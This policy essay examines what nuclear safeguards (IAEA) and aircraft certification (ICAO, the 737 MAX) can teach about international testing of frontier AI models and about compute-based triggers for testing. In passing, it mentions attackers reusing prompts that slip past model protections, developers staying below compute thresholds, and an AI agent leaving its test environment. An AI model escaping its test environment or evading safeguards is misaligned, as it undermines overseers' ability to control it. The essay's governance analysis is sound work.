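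Nuclear inspection is a modest operation for a system that covers nearly every country. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in autumn 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field over the past year, according to Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*. They worked at over 1,400 facilities and other locations, an average of about ten days each. The material under safeguards came to about 250,000 significant quantities. CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* puts the agency's staff at about 2,500, of whom only a few hundred are inspectors. The agency's regular budget is roughly €400 million a year, and more than a third of it goes to safeguards.

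The IAEA now plans inspections more selectively, because a fixed routine for every plant would waste visits. It draws up an approach for each state that takes account of what the state could do with its nuclear industry as a whole. By the end of 2018, it had such plans for 130 states, which held 97 per cent of the nuclear material under safeguards in states with comprehensive agreements (IAEA 2019).

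Each year the agency draws a conclusion about each state, and the wording depends on how much it could see. If a state has a comprehensive agreement and the Additional Protocol, the agency can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 31 states without the protocol, the IAEA could conclude this for 2024 only about the material they had declared. It drew no conclusion for 14 states that still used an outdated exemption for countries with little nuclear material, according to a table by Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA, 2026). An AI testing body could easily copy this practice. Its testers could state on the cyber model's certificate whether they had examined the weights or only queried the model over the internet, and they could decline to draw a conclusion if they had seen too little.

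If a state breaks its agreement, the matter goes to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. The statute says the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board has a lot of discretion over what counts as non-compliance and when to report it, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) explains. The Council can then impose sanctions if nine of its 15 members agree and none of the five permanent members uses its veto.

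### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq had a safeguards agreement throughout the 1980s, and inspectors regularly checked the material it declared. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, which the safeguards inspectors had been visiting. Those inspectors had no practical way to look for anything beyond the declared material.

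The Additional Protocol of 1997 was the main response. States that accept it must also declare uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit many more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there. The protocol is voluntary, but the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) describes the combination of the protocol and a comprehensive agreement as the current verification standard. An AI institution that tested only the models companies submitted would be in the same position as the inspectors at Tuwaitha. It could assess the cyber model entirely correctly and still be unaware of a more capable model that the same company used internally.

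North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992. The country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples indicated several operations over a longer period, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it declared. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April, and in May the Council only called on it to reconsider leaving. North Korea suspended its withdrawal and agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and reactors. It left the treaty in 2003, after that agreement collapsed, and tested a bomb in 2006.

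The inspectors found within about a year that North Korea's declaration was false, using physical evidence that the state could not alter. But the agency could not force its way into the two sites, and North Korea could end the inspections by leaving the treaty.

The Iranian case is still open. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes what followed. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July. In September Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections, and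 inspectors returned to many of the undamaged facilities. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution asking for reports on its uranium. New American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 stopped the inspections again, and from then until early June the agency could inspect only the Bushehr power plant.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent when the first attacks began. This contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities if Iran enriched it further for weapons. Inspectors are supposed to detect the loss of even one significant quantity within a month, but they have not been able to check the stockpile since June 2025 and don't know where it is. Satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored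 some of it, but the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that satellite monitoring cannot replace access.

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and because both can veto action by the Council, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers it unlikely to act. The Board had already put off the report three times, according to ABP Live. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that two months after the vote the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted material.

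Iran argues that its safeguards agreement contains no rules for wartime and that the agency should have condemned the attacks (Mehr News Agency's *ايران* printed its full reply). Grossi answers that no state can suspend such an agreement on its own. The dispute raises a problem that proposals for AI inspection rarely discuss, which is that a list of sites for inspectors is also useful to anyone who wants to attack those sites. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) records that some strategists already propose that rival powers deter each other by threatening each other's AI data centres. If states adopted that idea, a government would have good reason to hesitate before telling an international body where it kept its best models.

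A smaller dispute with Iran is over how early it must report new nuclear facilities. The agency originally asked states to send designs for new facilities, normally at least 180 days before any nuclear material arrived. It later replaced that rule with one that requires the designs as soon as a government decides to build. Iran stopped applying the newer rule in 2021, so the agency has had no early designs for the reactors Iran says it will build. AI regulators face the same choice between asking a company to notify them when it decides to train a large model and waiting until the finished model is 30 days from release.

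### Three criticisms and Belfield's replies

Belfield identifies three main criticisms of the comparison with the IAEA and answers each.

| Criticism | Belfield's reply |
|---|---|
| States agreed on the scale of the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about frontier AI | Key states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and evaluations will supply evidence about how serious the risks are |
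| AI is intangible software, whereas nuclear material is physical | A trained model may be intangible, but training needs costly equipment and energy, so outsiders can monitor it much as they monitor uranium enrichment |
| The IAEA has already failed | Most assessments find it very successful at building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for non-compliance |

The third reply is right about detection, with a large exception for Iraq before 1991. In North Korea the IAEA found the discrepancy, and in Iran it has said what it cannot verify. The failures came afterwards, when the Security Council had to act. Whether this counts as a failure of the IAEA depends on what one expects of an inspectorate. The agency's record is less reassuring if one wants an international body to stop the release of a dangerous model than if one wants it to give a reliable warning.

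Evaluations can reduce disagreement about how dangerous AI models are, but testers need access to the models first, and a government that doubts the danger has little reason to arrange it. Voluntary testing partly solves this problem, since CAISI already evaluates models without any international agreement on the danger.

### Does AI meet the conditions that make nuclear inspection work?

Hatz reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because we learn something from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. But copying an institution is harder than drawing lessons from it. The IAEA depends on at least five conditions, and AI meets some of them much better than others.

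Nuclear inspectors can count a scarce material. The obvious counterpart in AI is advanced chips, which are in one respect easier to control. Belfield points out that only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, whereas each type of equipment that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers. The five-gigawatt training run he thinks possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of advanced chips, and the site would be hard to hide.

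The comparison between chips and plutonium is weak in other respects too. A given quantity of plutonium makes a predictable number of bombs, but the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, and better training methods reduce the number needed. Accounting can reveal the theft of 8 kg of plutonium because the store then holds 8 kg less, but it can't reveal that someone has copied the weights of the cyber model, because the original is still there. Detection goals also lose their purpose. A one-month goal makes sense for highly enriched uranium because a thief would need days or weeks to make a bomb from it, but a thief with suitable computers could use a stolen model the same day. For finished models, strong security to prevent theft therefore matters more than detecting it later. Counting chips is still useful for detecting secret training runs.

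State control of nuclear facilities also makes inspection easier. Even when a private company runs a power plant, the government licenses it, guards the nuclear material and keeps the national records of that material on which the IAEA relies. AI companies own their data centres and models, and most governments keep no comparable register of either. Governments could pass laws to gain this control. Chemical weapons inspectors already enter private plants, which makes them a closer precedent here than the IAEA.

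An agreed measure of danger is harder to supply for AI. Experts have disputed the nuclear significant quantities for decades, and some think a skilled designer could make a bomb with much less than 8 kg of plutonium. But because states accept the figures, inspectors can use them to plan visits and judge when a loss is serious. The closest equivalent in AI is the amount of computation used in training. Belfield notes that several governments chose similar thresholds, around 10²⁶ operations, as a sign that a model needs closer scrutiny. He describes the thresholds as a stand-in for capability, because regulators often learn what a model can do only after training. No government can yet name a test score for the cyber model that would serve the same purpose as the 25 kg figure for uranium-235.

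Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons accept inspection and in return have a claim to share in civilian nuclear technology. Belfield would offer access to advanced chips on similar terms. Hatz describes a related plan, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which would combine domestic regulation with wide sharing of AI's benefits and restrict supplies for states that stay out. These offers could attract countries that need to import chips, but would be unlikely to attract the United States.

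The biggest gap in the comparison is probably that the IAEA mainly inspects states that have given up nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, including the United States and China, volunteer some of their civilian facilities for inspection. The agency's conclusions about these states cover only selected facilities, Nuclear Engineering International reports. An AI inspectorate that worked the same way would mainly examine the countries least likely to build the most capable systems. Washington might offer the cyber model for inspection, but that would not reassure anyone about the models it held back. To inspect the leading states on the same terms as others, the institution would need powers that the IAEA has never had.

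In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only after the two superpowers were each vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more states from getting the bomb. On this view, a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers see a similar interest in restraint. President Trump's rejection of global control in September 2026 suggests that the United States does not see it yet.

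The sanctions on Iran show how enforcement depends on agreement among the Security Council's permanent members. When the Board reported Iran to the Council in 2006, the Council first ordered Iran to halt some nuclear work and then passed several rounds of sanctions. When the Board reported Iran again in 2026, the rules were the same, but relations among the permanent members had changed, and two of them were likely to veto such measures.

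Some useful work needs less agreement than this. The IAEA opened 13 years before the NPT took effect, with a mandate to spread civilian nuclear technology and a limited right to inspect. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites while each country still had thousands of warheads aimed at the other. Rivals can also begin to cooperate on safety, although this can involve sensitive information. Hatz cites a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical contact and a great deal of trust. By the same reasoning, the United States and China could exchange general methods for testing cyber models well before either let the other's specialists examine its models.

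## What aircraft certification can and cannot teach

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes standards and audits how well states apply them. It does not test or approve aircraft, though people who call for an "ICAO for AI" often assume it does. National authorities do the testing, and other states accept most of the results without repeating the work. Governments therefore accept much less intrusion than under nuclear inspection, since no foreign inspector has to enter a factory. But the system depends on the certifying authority doing its job, which the American authority failed to do with the Boeing 737 MAX.

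### From design approval to accident report

The arrangement dates from a conference in Chicago in late 1944. The United States wanted airlines to fly freely, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. According to the newsletter Regroup Playbook, the delegates never really settled this and left landing rights to deals between pairs of countries. Their technical committees had more success with weather reporting, air traffic control and pilot licences. The resulting treaty, the Chicago Convention, lets ICAO adopt standards, which now fill 19 annexes. A state can depart from a standard, but under Article 38 it must notify ICAO, which informs the other members (the legal database PacLII has the text).

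The 737 MAX went through each stage of the process, starting with approval of its design. The authority in the manufacturer's country, which for Boeing is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reviews calculations and tests, then issues a type certificate. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, which first flew in 1967, so Boeing needed only an amended certificate, and the review concentrated on what had changed. The FAA granted the amended certificate on 8 March 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

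The FAA also approves the factory, checking that its quality controls will ensure each new aircraft matches the approved design. Every aircraft then needs its own certificate of airworthiness from the country that registers it, which was Indonesia for the aircraft that Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, bought. Lion Air also needed an operating licence, for which the Indonesian authority had to look at its maintenance, crew training and management.

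Countries may be asked to accept two foreign certificates, an airworthiness certificate for an individual aircraft and a type certificate for its design. Article 33 of ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) requires states to recognise an airworthiness certificate if the requirements behind it meet ICAO's minimum standards, so an Indonesian aircraft can land in Singapore without a new inspection. Article 33 does not mention type certificates. A country that wants to register aircraft of a foreign design must decide whether to accept the original approval, and bilateral agreements settle how much of the checking it repeats. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved the MAX later in March 2017, after relying on the FAA for much of the detailed checking.

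An aircraft that fails to meet a standard can still get a certificate. Under Articles 39 and 40, the authority lists every shortcoming on the certificate, and the aircraft may fly abroad only with the permission of each state it enters. AI certificates could work the same way. The testers might record that the cyber model's protections had failed against one kind of attack, and each government could then decide whether to allow the model into its country.

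Article 26 makes the country where an aircraft crashes responsible for the inquiry and lets the country of registration send observers. Annex 13, which sets standards for investigations, also lets the countries of the airline, the designer and the manufacturer take part. The stated purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and investigators should publish a final report within 12 months if they can.

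### How ICAO audits states

ICAO began its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme in 1999 and has since collected data from 187 states. Its auditors check whether a country has the laws, inspectors and expertise to oversee aviation. *USOAP Insight* (2026), the programme's newsletter, describes how ICAO trained more than 110 auditors to tell whether people actually use a written procedure. Anyone can look up a country's score on ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* page.

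ICAO announced in July 2026 that the global average score was 69 per cent in 2025. Countries were weakest at fixing known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out regular inspections. A low score can prompt reform. Nigeria's score rose from 70.12 per cent in 2023 to 91.45 per cent after a follow-up visit in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*.

However, ICAO audits few countries each year. It carried out 20 audit activities in 2025 and postponed seven. At that pace, reaching all 193 members once would take nearly ten years. The audits of 2025 produced 2,862 findings, and ICAO closed 985 in the same year. Serkan Simitcioglu, who oversees the programme, sees a need to explore time limits on old results. An auditor of AI testing institutes would need to visit far more often, because an institute that could test last year's models well may lack the staff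 or methods to test this year's. Yearly visits would be feasible, because only a few countries have institutes that test frontier models.

ICAO cannot fine a country with a low score, but the FAA downgrades countries that fail its separate assessment. Airlines from a downgraded country can keep their existing American routes, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones. American airlines must stop selling seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its top rating in September 2023. Between those dates, Mexican airlines could not expand in the United States, their largest foreign market. The sanction works because foreign airlines want access to the American market, so a small country could not put similar pressure on the FAA.

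### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and positioned differently, which changed how the aircraft handled. FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added software called MCAS to make the MAX handle like the older models. MCAS could push the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time, and if that sensor gave false readings, MCAS could push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it. These two problems were the first safety issues listed in the FAA's (2021) review of what Boeing had to fix.

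The FAA had left many of the checks to Boeing. American law allows the agency to authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, so it doesn't need to hire specialists in everything. According to Insurance Journal (2019), a later review found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX and that they knew too little about MCAS. The review also found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on employees who held FAA authority. During development, Boeing had raised the most that MCAS could move the tail surface at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA officials responsible did not know this, which put them in the same position as an AI tester who examines an early version of a model and certifies the final one.

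Investigators for the House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots, and hidden the existence of MCAS from pilots. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* noted that Republicans on the committee called the report partisan. But specialists from nine foreign authorities had already found that FAA oversight was weak, so that finding does not depend on the House report.

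On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the software activated in error, and Boeing began work on a fix. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The MAX stayed in service, and on 10 March 2019 one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people and bringing the total deaths to 346.

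Other governments did not wait for the FAA this time. The table shows the order in which the main authorities acted.

| Date in March 2019 | Action |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China tells its airlines to stop flying their 96 aircraft; Indonesia suspends its 11 about nine hours later; the FAA affirms that the MAX is airworthy |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia and Britain stop MAX flights in and out; EASA follows for Europe; the FAA still sees no reason to act |
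| 13 March | Hong Kong, Lebanon, Thailand and Canada impose bans; the United States grounds the aircraft |

Fortune (2019) described the British and Australian decisions as a departure from normal practice, since both countries usually followed the FAA. The legal basis for the decisions was also uncertain. A country may ground aircraft on its own register, but several closed their airspace to every MAX, including those with valid foreign certificates. FlightGlobal's *Why the Max grounding challenged principle of mutual recognition* points out that this appeared to contradict Article 33 of the convention. Article 9 offered a plausible defence of the bans, since it allows temporary restrictions for public safety if they apply to all nationalities alike.

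The FAA then invited its foreign counterparts to examine how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. Specialists from the FAA and NASA worked with authorities from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (Bellamy, 2019). They delivered the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) on 11 October, about four months after the FAA formally set up the group. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the group concluded that the FAA's limited involvement and poor awareness of MCAS left it unable to assess Boeing's plans for certifying the software. The group also recommended that authorities judge each change to an existing design by its effect on the whole aircraft.

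EASA no longer relied on the FAA's judgement of the repair. It reviewed the new design itself, looked at flight-control functions beyond MCAS and sent its own pilots to fly the aircraft. The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020. EASA followed about ten weeks later, in January 2021, and added its own conditions, such as letting pilots silence a false stall warning. China approved the modified aircraft in December 2021, but its airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

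### When the certifying state makes a mistake

Mutual recognition spread the FAA's mistake around the world. Indonesia and Ethiopia had relied on an American approval. Their own ICAO audit scores would not have revealed the problem, because ICAO checks whether an authority has sound procedures and enough staff but does not repeat the engineering analysis. A network of AI institutes that accepted CAISI's evaluation of the cyber model would run the same risk.

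The system corrected itself only after a second crash. China and Indonesia could ground the aircraft within a day because they controlled their own registers and needed nobody's consent. They acted on little evidence. The FAA said at first that it had no data to justify a grounding, and changed its position when satellite tracking and debris from the site suggested a link between the crashes. China and Indonesia were right this time, but a government could use the same freedom to block a rival's product for commercial reasons. An AI agreement should therefore probably allow immediate suspension but require the country to publish its reasons within a few weeks.

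Distrust between regulators does harm as well, by slowing approvals. Bloomberg's *Airlines Warn Max Clashes Have Fractured Plane-Approvals Process* (2019) reported a December 2019 warning from the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, that disputes between regulators could add years to the approval of new aircraft. Even a ten-week European re-examination would be a serious delay for an AI company with a 30-day schedule. But re-examination made the FAA's second approval credible abroad, and an AI network could limit the delay by giving a second institute the test records from the start.

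The joint review is the part most worth copying. Chinese specialists helped examine an American regulator's work during a trade war between the two countries. The United States agreed because foreign authorities had grounded an important American aircraft, and it needed their confidence to get the plane flying again. States could write such a review into an AI agreement, so that a serious incident would trigger it without new negotiations.

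When the FAA lifted its ban, it also used Article 33 to hold other countries to the minimum standards on which recognition had always depended. Under its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (posted in 2022), the FAA would restrict foreign MAX aircraft in American airspace if their home authorities had not required the new design or something equally safe.

### Certifying the cyber model like an aircraft

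Dario Amodei has proposed, roughly, that Congress give CAISI the powers over AI that the FAA has over aircraft. Under such a system, each stage of aircraft certification would have a counterpart for the American company's cyber model, though some would fit better than others.

| Stage | Aircraft | Cyber model |
|---|---|---|
| Design approval | The FAA examines the type | CAISI tests the model and its protections before day 30 |
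| Production | The FAA checks the factory | CAISI confirms that the version on sale is the one it tested |
| Operator's licence | The airline's country examines the airline | A regulator vets customers who want the full cyber capability |
| Foreign acceptance | Other authorities accept or review the approval | The British institute accepts CAISI's result or repeats some tests |
| Accident inquiry | The country of the crash leads | Barbados leads if an attacker uses the model against a Barbadian bank |

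The comparison first fails at design approval, because nobody has agreed how often an AI model may fail. For large aircraft, regulators accept a failure that would destroy the aircraft only if it is extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet that flew ten million hours a year would have such a failure about once a century. Engineers can estimate these rates because they know how often parts break. The cyber model has no comparable figure, and Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that even methods for measuring cyber capability are still in dispute. OpenAI's plan for American regulation would have CAISI develop these methods with the companies it measures, which is uncomfortably close to how the FAA worked with Boeing. Khan adds that with only about five frontier developers, the government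 could do the assessments itself. The FAA's reason for delegating, that there is too much to check, is therefore weaker for AI.

Even a low failure rate would be less reassuring for AI than for aircraft, because attackers, unlike worn parts, try to cause failures when they will do the most damage. If a model's protections stop 99.99 per cent of dangerous requests, about ten in every 100,000 will get through, and attackers can reuse whatever wording worked.

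Aircraft certification mostly doesn't cover deliberate misuse. Regulators assume a trained crew that wants to land safely, and ICAO deals with hijacking in a separate annex on security. Misuse by customers is one of the main dangers of the cyber model, so testers would have to examine the company's customer checks and monitoring as well as the model.

Frequent updates are another difficulty. Boeing needed about five years to get the MAX through certification, and Article 41 exempts an aircraft type from a new airworthiness standard if the manufacturer submitted the prototype less than three years after ICAO adopted the standard. An AI company may change its model within weeks of release, and Ho and colleagues doubt that an international body could keep its standards up to date at this speed. Regulators usually review only the changes to a derivative aircraft, but this is risky for AI because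 further training can alter behaviour the developer did not mean to change. A fixed set of automated tests on the whole model would be more reliable, and could run overnight after every update.

The last difference is in enforcement. An aircraft has to land somewhere, so any country can keep it out by closing its airports. This power has limits, as became clear in 2022, when Russia allowed its airlines to register aircraft that they had leased from foreign owners. The Canadian Bar Association's *Unlawful Seizure* describes how Ireland and Bermuda revoked the airworthiness certificates of several of these aircraft. The airlines could no longer legally fly them abroad on those certificates, but they still had the aircraft and could go on using them at home. A stolen copy of the cyber model's weights would be even harder to control, because it could be used against a foreign target without passing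 through any airport. But while the company keeps the weights secure and sells access online, a certificate has some force, because a regulator can order the company to stop serving customers.

### Building the rules from accidents

Supporters of the comparison reply that aviation also started without known failure rates. Its rules developed in response to accidents. After several Comet jets broke up in the air in the 1950s, investigators traced the breakups to metal fatigue, and manufacturers began to test for it more thoroughly. A collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956 helped persuade Congress to create the FAA. In 2025 airlines made 38 million flights and had 85 accidents, four of them fatal.

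Regroup Playbook argues that AI could adopt the reporting system behind this record. Pilots, airlines and manufacturers report mistakes and near misses with some protection against the reports being used against them in court, though gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing remain punishable. They classify incidents the same way everywhere, so authorities can compare them. Clément Delangue's proposal that AI developers share full records of what their agents do would supply something like a flight recorder.

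This is a good answer for frequent incidents that are not too serious. Developers would not have to wait for governments to agree on failure rates before reporting an agent that left its test environment, and the reports would eventually help testers estimate such rates. But the approach works poorly for rare disasters. One accident caused 260 of the 387 deaths in 2025, according to ICAO, and an attack on a power grid or hospital network could harm many more people before anyone had learned from it. The FAA had a warning from the Lion Air crash, but the same fault killed another 157 people less than five months later.

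AI incidents are also harder to recognise than airliner crashes. A bank may not notice an intrusion or know that the intruder used a particular model. Agreeing on what counts as a reportable incident could take years. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not settled on a definition of the serious incidents it covers.

Investigation is a weak point in aviation too. It was among the lowest-scoring areas in ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024*, averaging 56.05 per cent. Many countries would probably have similar trouble with AI incidents, and they would start with less of the evidence. After a crash in its territory, a country has the wreckage and usually the flight recorders. If someone used the cyber model to rob a bank in Barbados, investigators there would have the bank's damaged systems, but the record of what the model did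 would be on the company's computers in the United States. Under Annex 13, other countries are expected to hand over relevant information when the investigating country asks. An AI version would need the same rule, and would also have to require developers to keep their records long enough for investigators to request them.

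## Deciding which AI systems must be tested

Developers release far more AI models than anyone could test thoroughly, and most of them do nothing dangerous. An AI testing institution therefore needs a trigger, meaning a rule for deciding which models must be tested. Aviation authorities don't need such a rule for airliners, because every airliner must have a certificate. The triggers in existing laws and proposals are based on the computing power used in training, measured capability, the size of the developer or the intended use.

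### Computing power as a trigger

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the EU AI Act sets its training-compute threshold at 10²⁵ operations, while California (in SB 53) and New York use 10²⁶. Thresholds in treaty proposals vary much more. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* found suggestions from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, including two that would ban training only above 10²⁷, a million times the lowest threshold in that review.

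A developer has to plan its computing power before training starts, so a regulator can learn of a large model months before its release. Big training runs also need big data centres, which are hard to hide. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, so the amount of computation is a reasonable first filter.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that regulators rely on the number developers report and have no independent technical means of confirming it.

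Training compute is also a rough guide to capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates the training compute of some models and combines their benchmark results into a single index. The table compares five of its compute estimates with the two legal thresholds.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Index score | Over 10²⁵? | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
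| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No | No |

Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, scores about the same as Grok 4 but used roughly one eighty-sixth of the computation. GPT-4 is above the European threshold, while Kimi K2.5 is below it despite scoring 22 points higher. Epoch marks the computation figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, so GPT-5 may be above the Californian threshold, but the estimates would have to be badly wrong to remove the mismatch between computation and scores.

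Developers can also gain capability without a large training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe four ways to stay under a threshold: training a smaller existing model further, reusing parts of other models, enlarging a model, or using an unusual amount of computing power when the model runs. None of the regimes that *Beyond Training* compares imposes duties based on computing power used after training.

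### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

Training methods improve, so developers need less computation each year to reach the same capability. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years:

computation needed = original computation ÷ *r*ᵗ

Suppose a testing body sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations because models trained with that much computation can break into banks' computer systems. If the computation needed for that ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, then two years later a developer can train an equally capable model with 10²⁶ ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, without triggering a test. If it falls to a sixth each year, about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations are enough after two years, which is less than Kimi K2.5 used.

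*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports published estimates that the compute needed to train an equivalent model falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. The last column shows how long it takes before a model equivalent to one trained with 10²⁶ operations can also be trained with less compute than the European threshold.

| Yearly fall | Needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Under 10²⁵ after |
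|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

The bottom row would make computation useless as a trigger for testing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, estimates that 16 advanced chips can perform 10²² operations in about a week, so 4.6 × 10²⁰ operations would take them about eight hours. At threefold a year, a computation threshold remains useful for a good while if somebody keeps adjusting it.

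The largest training runs are also growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that they double in size about every six months, which makes them 16 times larger after two years. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more and more models that are ordinary for their time, while it misses equally dangerous models trained with less compute.

Proposals therefore disagree about which way the threshold should move. Belfield expects the 10²⁶ threshold to rise so that it affects only a few frontier systems, while the draft treaty would probably have to lower its thresholds as training methods improved. Raising a threshold keeps the testers' workload manageable and limits testing to the newest models, whereas lowering it keeps testing focused on a particular danger, such as the ability to break into a bank. A charter should state which purpose its threshold serves, because a body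 concerned with a particular danger will miss more of the models that pose it if it raises the threshold every year.

The threshold needs to be revised quickly in either case. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the EU lets the European Commission change its threshold by delegated act, without a vote of the full Parliament. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a plan by Miotti and Wasil for states to review the threshold in Geneva at least once a year, and an argument by Heim and Koessler for revisions as often as every couple of months. If the yearly fall is threefold, the threshold would be three times too high by the next annual meeting, and if it is sixtyfold, the threshold would have to halve about every two months.

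The draft treaty has a better method than guessing the rate. It bans training above 10²⁴ operations, monitors runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and provides for tests of the resulting models. If these models are more capable than expected, the treaty's technical body can adjust the thresholds. A less restrictive institution could do the same by testing a sample of models just below its threshold. Its charter could also cut the threshold to a third of its level every year unless members voted to keep it, so that a deadlock would not weaken coverage.

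### Capability, company size and intended use

The United States selects models by capability. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to run classified tests of models' cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

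A capability trigger targets dangerous capabilities directly, so it would cover the American company's cyber model however little computation the company had used. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it meets the trigger, and under the American order the developer decides whether to start. A dangerous model could also fall below the threshold if testers fail to draw out its full capabilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects evaluations as the main trigger because they cannot cover every risk a model might pose.

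The American government keeps its threshold secret and shares it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Secrecy may make it harder for a developer to keep a system just below the threshold, but states would struggle to agree on a threshold that most of them were not allowed to see.

Quick capability tests may be more useful for exempting models from full testing than for identifying dangerous ones. *International Agreements on AI Safety* summarises Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A failure could exempt a model from the full test if the testers had made a good attempt to elicit the skill.

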